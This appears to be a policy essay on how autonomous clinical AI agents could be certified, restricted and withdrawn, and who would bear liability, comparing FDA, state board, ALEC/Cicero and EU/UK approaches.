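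The case against the exchange is that patients bear the uncertainty, often without knowing it, and that the company would have less reason to look for faults once the product was earning money. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are already looser than they should be and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. A lawyer in the same article expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates. MedTech Dive reports that the discussion paper makes monitoring the manufacturer's responsibility, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and insurers.

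The earlier FDA guidance that Lenz cites is a limited precedent for the exchange. It allowed data collected after release to settle remaining questions about a device's *effectiveness*. A blood-pressure agent that turns out to be ineffective wastes time and leaves some patients undertreated, but an unsafe one may already have injured people by the time the problem is found.

The exchange is reasonable when mistakes are discovered quickly and clinicians can correct them, and when the certificate limits the number of patients. A doubling of serious errors from 1% to 2% adds 80 errors over eight months if the agent makes 1,000 decisions a month, but 80,000 if it makes a million. The company should also have to fund the monitoring in advance and lose its permission automatically if the reviews stop. Any such exchange would be hard to justify for a system that orders clot-dissolving drugs.

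In 2025, Jacob Rosenthal, Ashley Beecy and Mert Sabuncu proposed *dynamic deployment*, a trial design that would blur the boundary between testing and use. A conventional trial tests a frozen version of the model, which is then released. In dynamic deployment, researchers treat the model, its users and their workflow as one system, which can keep changing while they measure its effects. Researchers testing the blood-pressure agent might give a new version to 5% of patients at first, and expand its use only if those patients did at least as well as patients on the old version.

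This suits software that changes every few months, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. If the agent went through six versions, each used with 500 patients, a good overall result would show that the company's way of testing and releasing updates had worked so far, but not that the sixth version was safe. A certifier could reasonably give such a company more freedom to make small changes, but a switch to a new foundation model should still require the entry exam.

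### Restriction, suspension and revocation

A certifier that finds a fault can restrict, suspend or revoke the certificate. A restriction might exclude dose changes or patients who take lithium. A suspension lasts until the company fixes the fault. After a revocation, the company would have to apply again from the beginning.

The ALEC draft gives a state licensing director all three powers, as well as the power to issue reprimands and impose probation and fines. The director may suspend a licence if the data indicate drift or worse safety outcomes. But any adverse action requires written findings supported by substantial evidence, and the company can challenge it in court. Those protections are appropriate for revocation but could make suspension too slow, although many states let agencies suspend a licence in an emergency before a hearing.

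Others could stop a system sooner. The company can switch it off or return to full human review, as Utah requires of Nolla after a severe adverse event. Under Bressman's proposal, a hospital's AI committee could turn the system off locally. The foundation model's supplier can also end the service by retiring the model, even if nothing is wrong with it.

The certifier can restrict the agent without waiting eight months for statistical proof. If someone reports that the agent told a woman with swollen lips to rest, an examiner can rerun her conversation 100 times that afternoon, which would be impossible with a doctor. If the agent gives the same advice in 30 runs, that is enough evidence to restrict it the same day. Revocation should require more, such as repeated failures, concealed incidents, or a fault that the company can't fix.

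A company can also return its software to the last version that worked, a remedy that has no equivalent for doctors. This would often be better than suspension because patients keep the service. The company can't do this if its supplier has retired the old model, so a certificate should require it to keep the previous certified version available for as long as the supplier allows, and to have a plan for when it no longer can.

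Withdrawing a widely used system can itself harm patients. Suppose 100,000 people get their blood-pressure tablets through the agent, in supplies of 90 days. If it stops, about 1,100 of them will run out each day. At five minutes per renewal, replacing the agent would take a dozen doctors working full-time, and patients might need them within a week. Some people would stop taking their tablets, which is dangerous with certain drugs. Suddenly stopping a beta blocker, for example, can bring on a heart attack in someone with heart disease.

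The ALEC draft requires each company to have a plan for insolvency, revocation or leaving the market. The company must transfer all patient data to a named custodian within 72 hours, in a format that other systems can read, and set aside money for the transfer. It must also keep insurance for later malpractice claims. If it doesn't carry out the plan, the state can seize its surety bond, a financial guarantee of at least $50,000, or 50 cents per patient for a company with 100,000 patients.

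Patients need someone to renew their prescriptions as well as a transfer of their records. The draft doesn't require the company to arrange for clinicians to take over, and the events its plan must cover don't include suspension, which would interrupt care just as suddenly. A better plan would name those clinicians and show that they could handle the number of patients. Unless the fault made continued treatment dangerous, the agent could first stop accepting new patients while doctors extended existing prescriptions by 30 days, starting with the patients at greatest risk from a gap in treatment. The company would also have to find and contact people the fault had already affected, since some might still be taking the wrong dose.

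## Who would run certification, and who would be liable

Suppose the blood-pressure agent treats patients in 30 states, and a pharmacist in Ohio reports that it has doubled a dose for no good reason. Ohio's medical board can discipline doctors but not an AI agent. The FDA can act against an unsafe device but doesn't license anyone to practise medicine. No single US body can now examine such a system, permit it to treat patients, and withdraw that permission nationwide. The proposals would either create such a body or divide the work among several.

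### Federal and state authority

States oversee the practice of medicine and the federal government regulates medical devices, as Law360 notes in an account of the dispute over Utah's pilot. This division works well when the device and its user are separate. For example, the FDA clears a blood-pressure cuff, and a state licenses the doctor who acts on the reading. An AI agent that interprets the reading and writes the prescription does some of the work of both the device and the doctor.

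An AI agent that prescribes drugs may need both FDA clearance and a state licence. Federal law generally requires a prescription drug to be prescribed by a practitioner licensed by law, and state law determines who that is. FDA clearance alone wouldn't let the agent prescribe in a state that recognises only human prescribers. If it had only a state licence, its maker might be selling an unauthorised device.

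The FDA has so far left much of this field to others. Some legal experts told Law360 that the FDA is choosing not to oversee chatbots, and that this lets companies avoid duties federal law already imposes.

States are filling the gap in different ways. Lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa have advanced bills to license AI that diagnoses or prescribes without human supervision, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. Penn LDI counts more than 250 state bills that affect AI. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls Utah's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" and has urged states to set clear standards instead of letting developers set the terms. If each state wrote its own exam, a developer might have to pass dozens of them, and a patient could lose access to the agent when she crossed a state border.

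Congress could prevent this. Bergman points out that a presidential order can't override state law on its own, because the Constitution gives that power to Congress. Federal agencies can sometimes override it too, but only if a statute authorizes them to. Bergman wants Congress to make federal certification binding on the states but let them decide on scope of practice, supervision, enforcement, transparency and insurance coverage.

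Under that arrangement, a state couldn't set its own competence exam for the agent but could still forbid it to prescribe. Similarly, nurse practitioners take national certification exams, but only about half the states let them practise without an agreement with a doctor. Binding certification would save developers from repeating tests, but it wouldn't give them a national market.

Existing device law also stops states from adding safety or effectiveness requirements to those that federal law places on a device. The maker of an FDA-approved agent could argue that a state's competence exam is such a requirement, and the state would reply that it was regulating medical practice. Courts will have to decide whether states can require the exam unless Congress settles the question.

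The states' best precedent is a March 2025 ruling in which a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule on tests that laboratories design and run themselves. The court held that these tests are professional services, not devices. ALEC's draft compares some clinical AI to them. But the tests depend on trained staff in a laboratory regulated under a separate federal law, while a company can sell the same software to every clinic in the country, which makes it look much more like a product.

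### The Healthy Technology Act of 2025

In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act in Congress, which Bressman and colleagues mention in their proposal. The bill would allow AI to count as a practitioner who can prescribe a drug if both the state authorises it to prescribe that drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the system.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and has not become law. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

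Even if the bill passed, it would not create a certification scheme. It includes no exam or supervised period, so each state would have to decide whether to require them. A 510(k) clearance would satisfy the federal condition, but a maker can get one without showing that its product chooses drugs as well as a doctor does.

### The candidate certifiers

Six kinds of body could run all or part of a certification scheme:

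| Body | Authority today | Expertise | Funding | Risk to independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Devices, but not medical practice | Strong on software, weaker on supervising practice | Taxes and company fees | Political pressure and reliance on fees | Could start now, though new rules take years |
| Office of Clinical AI Oversight | None until Congress acts | Would have to hire it | Developers' fees | Reliance on fees | Slow to set up |
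| Public-private national board | None of its own | Could combine medicine and AI | Government and industry | Companies may help write their own exam | Fairly quick if voluntary |
| State medical boards | Doctors | Medicine, with little on software | Doctors' licence fees | Doctors would judge a competitor | Slow across 50 states |
| Separate state AI board | None until the state passes a law | Mixed | Applicants' fees | The governor can dismiss members | Fixed deadlines |
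| Private accreditors | None of their own, though Medicare relies on some | Hospital quality | Fees from those they accredit | They need to keep customers | Quick |

**The FDA** is the only candidate that can already keep a dangerous product off the national market. At a meeting in November 2024, RAPS reports, its advisers disagreed about whether the FDA, the manufacturer or the health system should be accountable for generative devices. Some asked whether the agency should be involved at all, since it doesn't regulate medical practice. One adviser, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo, thought local governance probably mattered most because values are often local. Differences in values are a good reason to let a hospice and a trauma centre use the same system differently. But they don't affect whether the system recognises a swollen airway, so a national body can test that once for everyone.

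Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an **Office of Clinical AI Oversight** inside the US health department. The office would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard and advise developers before they apply. To set the standard, it would consult the specialty boards, the Joint Commission (which accredits hospitals) and the council that accredits residency programmes.

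Developers' fees would fund the office, as they fund part of the FDA's work. If the office cost $40 million a year and certified 80 products, a flat fee would be $500,000 per product. A large technology company could easily afford that, but a start-up might not survive it, so a fee based on the number of patients would be fairer. Charging a company the same whether it passes or fails would make relying on fees less risky. A bigger problem is that many autonomous systems would still be devices, so unless the statute clearly divided responsibility between the new office and the FDA, their makers would have to deal with both.

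**A public-private board**, one of Patel and Blumenthal's options, could start without a new law if hospitals or insurers required its certificate. Industry groups like the general idea. CTA, which represents consumer technology companies, has told the FDA that partnerships between the agency, developers and healthcare organisations could build workable oversight, and that the agency should avoid burdensome mandates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants industry and standards bodies to help the FDA develop the evaluation standards.

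The USMLE is a good precedent for a private exam with public consequences. Two non-profit organisations run it, and state boards decide whom to license. Medical schools don't approve the questions their students will face. Developers could reasonably comment on topics and test formats, as long as they had no say over individual questions, pass marks or results.

**State medical boards** know how to investigate complaints about care, but most would struggle to hire enough software specialists, which supports Rittenberg and colleagues' doubts about the boards' expertise. Board members may also have a financial interest in keeping AI out. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, once told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, which they often sold for less than dentists did. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that such a board can be sued under antitrust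 law unless the state actively supervises it.

**Private accreditors** already have considerable influence over hospitals, because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, accepts the Joint Commission's accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions. In September 2025, the commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI, with a voluntary certification to follow. That scheme concerns how well a hospital manages its AI, which is close to the question of local privileges, but it doesn't establish that a particular system is competent.

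Private certifiers also depend on the companies they assess. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. A private body could run exams or inspect clinics well enough, but a public authority should check its work and be able to overrule it.

The FDA is the most practical certifier for the next few years, with an independent organisation writing the exam. Each of the other national options needs a new statute or the voluntary cooperation of hospitals and insurers. FDA approval would give states common evidence to use, but it wouldn't settle what the system may do in each state.

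### How Bressman and colleagues divide the work

Bressman and colleagues would ideally have a new federal digital licensing board oversee the whole scheme. According to Penn LDI, they also suggest how existing bodies could share the work:

- The FDA would assess systems before release.
- Accredited health systems would run the supervised pilots.
- State medical boards would handle continuing oversight and discipline.
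- A federal body would coordinate the boards and harmonise their standards.

This gives most of the jobs to organisations with relevant experience. The FDA already reviews software, and teaching hospitals already supervise trainees who aren't ready to work alone.

Discipline is the weakest part. Suspending a doctor usually removes a danger to patients in one place, but if Ohio's board suspended the blood-pressure agent and Indiana's did not, the same fault could go on harming patients in Indiana. Fifty boards might also investigate the same error separately, each with too few cases to see a pattern. A national complaints database would help, but the federal coordinating body would also need the power to suspend a system everywhere. State boards could then concentrate on local matters, such as whether a clinic was supervising the agent properly.

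### The ALEC and Cicero Institute boards

The ALEC draft does almost the opposite, giving one state official control over nearly everything. It closely follows a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale. The institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) argues that patients will use AI whatever legislators do, and that shortages and waiting times are harming people now. It bases the bill on states' authority over medical practice and says the bill would regulate the service instead of the code.

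A governor would appoint a board of nine: four licensed healthcare providers, one member of the public, and four people with expertise in fields such as AI, ethics or health administration. None of the nine would have to be a physician. The board would mostly give advice, and the director of the state licensing division would make the final decisions. Applicants' fees would eventually cover the costs. Cicero also offers a version with no board, in which a licensing department would consult outsiders.

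#### The two-thirds vote

The Cicero Institute worries that human professionals will use the rules to protect their income. Its main safeguard, which is also in the ALEC draft, requires six of the nine votes and written evidence of a risk to patients for any new benchmark. The same requirement applies to any other general rule that materially restricts what licensed AI services may do or makes market entry materially harder.

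The North Carolina case shows that the concern about protectionism is reasonable, but the safeguard goes further than the problem requires. If all four healthcare providers and the public member wanted a new restriction, they would have only five votes. The four other experts, some of whom may come from the AI industry, could block it by themselves. The draft has no conflict-of-interest rule for board members, although a state's general ethics law might supply one. Members serve at the governor's pleasure, so a governor who wanted to attract AI companies could replace anyone who voted for stricter rules.

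Under the rule, the director also needs six votes to tighten a general standard but none to relax one. If monitoring showed that several agents gave unsafe advice to people with kidney disease, the director could suspend each product separately without the board's approval, but would probably need the six votes to introduce a common kidney test for all future applicants.

A fairer rule would limit how many seats people with a financial interest could hold, whether they were doctors or technologists. It would also require written evidence for relaxing or tightening a safety standard.

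#### Automatic provisional licences

Another safeguard is meant to stop regulators from blocking a company by doing nothing. The director has 30 days to say whether an application is complete and another 90 days to decide, or 120 if research on patients needs a full ethical review. If the director misses the deadline, the applicant automatically receives a provisional licence once its representative swears that the company meets the requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. The licence lasts 90 days or until the director decides, whichever comes first.

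Deadlines are useful because a start-up can run out of money while it waits. But this one puts patients at risk if the office is understaffed. If 12 companies applied at once and the office could assess only four in time, eight systems could start treating patients based only on their makers' claims. The director could still limit patient numbers or require doctors to review decisions, but an office too busy to assess the application may not do that either. An automatic licence could also make the company eligible for a provisional licence in other states that recognise the first state's scheme.

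Drug regulation has a similar rule that protects patients better. A company can generally begin a clinical trial 30 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objects. That permission covers only a trial, with an approved protocol and consenting volunteers, not sale of the drug. If a certification decision on a clinical AI were late, the company could likewise be allowed to run the system in shadow deployment, or with a doctor approving every decision. It could then start collecting evidence while patients still had someone checking the system.

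#### Other regulators

The draft gives the director exclusive authority over licensed AI services and bars other licensing boards from making rules of professional conduct that restrict or set conditions on their use. Read literally, this could stop a pharmacy board from requiring pharmacists to confirm an AI's order for a blood thinner before dispensing it. Other boards could still regulate the independent conduct of doctors and pharmacists, but it is unclear where that conduct ends and reliance on AI begins. Pharmacists are one of the few independent checks on a prescribing agent, so the draft should protect their right to question an order.

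The ALEC draft also presumes that clinical AI services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific safety risk backed by data. There is little data on new systems, so this presumption favours the products about which least is known. The draft partly offsets this by requiring companies to meet its licensing benchmarks.

### The UK and the EU

The General Medical Council licenses doctors across the UK, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices nationally, so Britain doesn't have the American conflict between states and the federal government. UK law still limits prescribing to human professionals such as doctors and suitably qualified nurses and pharmacists, so certifying an agent as competent would not allow it to prescribe. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, with recommendations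 due in 2026. The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, a sandbox in which companies and regulators work through problems with particular products.

In the European Union, private organisations called *notified bodies* assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices, and national authorities supervise these bodies. The EU's AI Act classes AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk, which adds duties on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. Member states license doctors separately. Like Britain, the EU has kept medical AI within device law and has not created a clinician-style licence for it.

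### Responses to the FDA's discussion paper

Patients, healthcare providers and device companies were among those who commented on the FDA's August paper, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). RAPS describes the advice in the 500-odd comments as widely varied. The main groups disagree more about who should test these products and what a pass should mean than about whether to test them.

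The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gives the clearest defence of existing device law. It would test specific tasks instead of general competency, and it accepts the FDA's risk grid as a guide to how much evidence a company needs. But it says the grid must not become a new classification system or automatically determine which review a product goes through, because the law already settles both questions.

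The Chamber also wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before placing it on the grid. This would leave some products untested. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give personalised wellness advice, and said the feature needed no FDA submission, MedTech Dive reports. Under the Chamber's approach, a feature like this might never reach a competency exam. The Chamber is right to put the device question first, because the FDA can't regulate functions that aren't devices, but this still leaves patients relying on advice that no regulator has examined.

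**Device makers** have leaned the same way, though the statements from their main trade group, AdvaMed, come from earlier debates. In January 2025, AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had enough power to regulate generative products before and after sale, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways, according to RAPS. In a later consultation on AI devices in general, AdvaMed said existing quality rules provided "robust mechanisms" for checking a device's design and monitoring the device after sale, MedTech Dive reported. 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation* reports that the group wants the FDA to be the lead regulator.

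UpDoc's clearance, described in Hooper Lundy's *FDA authorizes first Software as a Medical Device incorporating a patient-facing LLM*, supports AdvaMed's case on narrow products, but the competency exam is meant for systems that make their own clinical judgments.

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants oversight based on risk, according to its *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*. In June 2026 its governing body voted to seek laws requiring AI tools to work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction, as *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) reports. The same resolution calls for transparent data on safety and effectiveness that others can audit. The AMA could therefore support an exam for AI assistants, but licensing AI to run a rural clinic without doctors would contradict its policy. It has also warned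 Congress against fragmented or duplicative rules, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities*, and that warning counts against 50 separate state schemes.

**Hospitals and other providers** want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, Vaidya reports. The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade group, filed its recommendations on the last day for comments, according to its *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). It had already told the FDA, in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, that existing device frameworks don't fully account for bias, invented answers and drift. It wants flexible rules with safeguards for privacy and safety. These positions are closer to the FDA's view of the problem than device makers' positions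 are, but they don't endorse licensing.

Patients asked for stronger reporting in 2025, and a public record of errors would benefit them even if the FDA never adopted a competency exam.

The strongest support for the competency approach comes from the physicians and lawyers who proposed it, and from some consultants and lawyers who advise device companies. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the paper was a step in the right direction and acknowledged that generative AI is "a totally different beast". The two sides could still agree on a good deal. The tasks the Chamber wants tested overlap with the FDA's list, so the agency could introduce much of the exam under existing law without using the word "competency".

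### Who is liable when a patient is harmed

Certification can reduce injuries but won't prevent them all, and current law may not give injured patients a clear defendant. A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and caused the injury. A patient harmed by a defective product can sue its maker, in many US states without proving carelessness, but US courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. The EU's revised product liability directive, by contrast, covers software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

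In the United States, the type of FDA review can also affect a patient's right to sue. In 1996 the Supreme Court allowed state lawsuits over the safety of a 510(k) device, but in 2008 it ruled that premarket approval blocks most such suits. Bergman's plan to make federal certification binding on states could raise the same issue. Congress should state explicitly that patients keep the right to sue, because an exam that samples a system's abilities can't rule out negligence in a particular case.

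#### Shifting liability as autonomy grows

Under the scale proposed by Bressman and colleagues, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable when a system has a restricted licence or performs higher-risk functions. Developers become liable as systems gain autonomy for lower-risk functions. Dattani reports that this would include liability for malpractice, and that clear rules would help a market for AI insurance to develop. Insurers might then act as an extra check, because a company whose premiums doubled after a run of errors would have a reason to fix the errors long before its licence was due for renewal.

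For the blood-pressure agent, the clinic and its doctor would be liable for dose changes that the doctor approves, and the developer for routine renewals that the agent makes alone. This rule is simple, and it stops developers from selling an autonomous product while blaming a doctor who never saw the case.

It is less fair to the supervising doctor. Suppose she reviews 100 of the agent's dose changes a day, 250 days a year. If 1% are wrong and she catches half of those, she will miss 125 errors a year. If one missed error in 100 leads to a claim, she can expect about one claim a year, far more than most doctors face. She would be responsible for many more decisions than she could make herself, after a two-minute check of each.

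The scale also assigns liability by how independently the system was working, even though the cause of an error may lie elsewhere. These are four ways in which a wrong dose could reach a patient after a doctor had approved it:

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it | Who is liable on a literal reading of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| The agent confused pounds with kilograms | The product's maker | Doctor and clinic |
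| The foundation model changed without notice | The model's supplier | Doctor and clinic |
| The clinic turned off potassium warnings | The clinic | Doctor and clinic |
| The doctor approved 60 doses in two minutes | The doctor, or the clinic that set the workload | Doctor and clinic |

*Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Delivery* opposes medical licences for independent AI products and would place liability on the parties best able to reduce the risk. That principle gives better results in the first two cases. It is harder to apply when a patient sees only a wrong dose and can't know which company caused it. The law could let her recover full damages from the company that provides the service, which would then have to recover the other companies' shares from them.

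#### The demand that developers answer for failures

The principle also supports part of what hospitals and doctors are asking for. They usually can't inspect a model's training or test the model on thousands of cases, but its developer can. If developers were liable for every error, though, clinics would have less reason to check the system on their own patients or give reviewers enough time. Developers should be liable for faults in the product and for known weaknesses they failed to disclose, and clinics for using the product outside its certified scope, changing its safeguards or ignoring warnings.

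"Developers" also needs a definition. The start-up that built the agent may have little money, while the company that supplied its foundation model may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If the supplier's contract with the start-up excludes responsibility for medical use, a liability rule that covers only the start-up will do little to make the foundation model safer.

#### Insurance and damage limits in the ALEC draft

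The ALEC draft makes the licensed company that operates the AI responsible. Once a patient reasonably relies on its service, the company has a professional duty to that patient and can be sued for falling below the standard of a prudent human provider. Every company with supervised or autonomous AI must appoint a licensed physician as medical director, but the director isn't automatically liable for what the system does. Patients would therefore know whom to sue, but the draft doesn't settle how much the company could recover from its model supplier.

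Each company must carry malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, adjusted for the number of patients. The draft's example is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. A system that treated 100,000 people and seriously injured one in 10,000 would face ten claims. At $800,000 each, the claims would total $8 million, leaving $5 million uninsured, and the minimum bond would cover only $50,000 of that. If a doctor with 2,000 patients has $3 million in cover, the same protection per patient for 100,000 people would require $150 million. Regulators should therefore set cover by patient numbers and treat the example as a minimum for very small services.

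The draft also lets each state choose a limit on non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain or disability, during the provisional period. The limit applies only if the company has substantially complied with the act and did not cause harm deliberately, recklessly or through gross negligence. The Cicero Institute says the aim is to encourage companies to enter the market. Some states already limit these damages for doctors, so applying the same limit to AI companies in those states would not be special treatment.

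Such limits affect some patients much more than others. Suppose the limit is $250,000 and the same error causes two people to have strokes, leaving each with $1 million in non-economic losses. An engineer who also has $3 million in lost earnings and care costs would receive $3.25 million, or 81% of the total loss. A retired woman with $100,000 in care costs would receive $350,000, or 32%. Many of the blood-pressure agent's patients would also be retired.

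The draft requires provisional services with fully autonomous AI to warn patients that their damages may be limited. The limit also applies to supervised services, but the draft's disclosure for those services doesn't mention it. At the least, every patient whose right to compensation is reduced should be told before treatment. A state that wants to attract new companies could also pay the amount above the limit from a fund financed by licence fees, so that patients injured by a provisional service would still be fully compensated.
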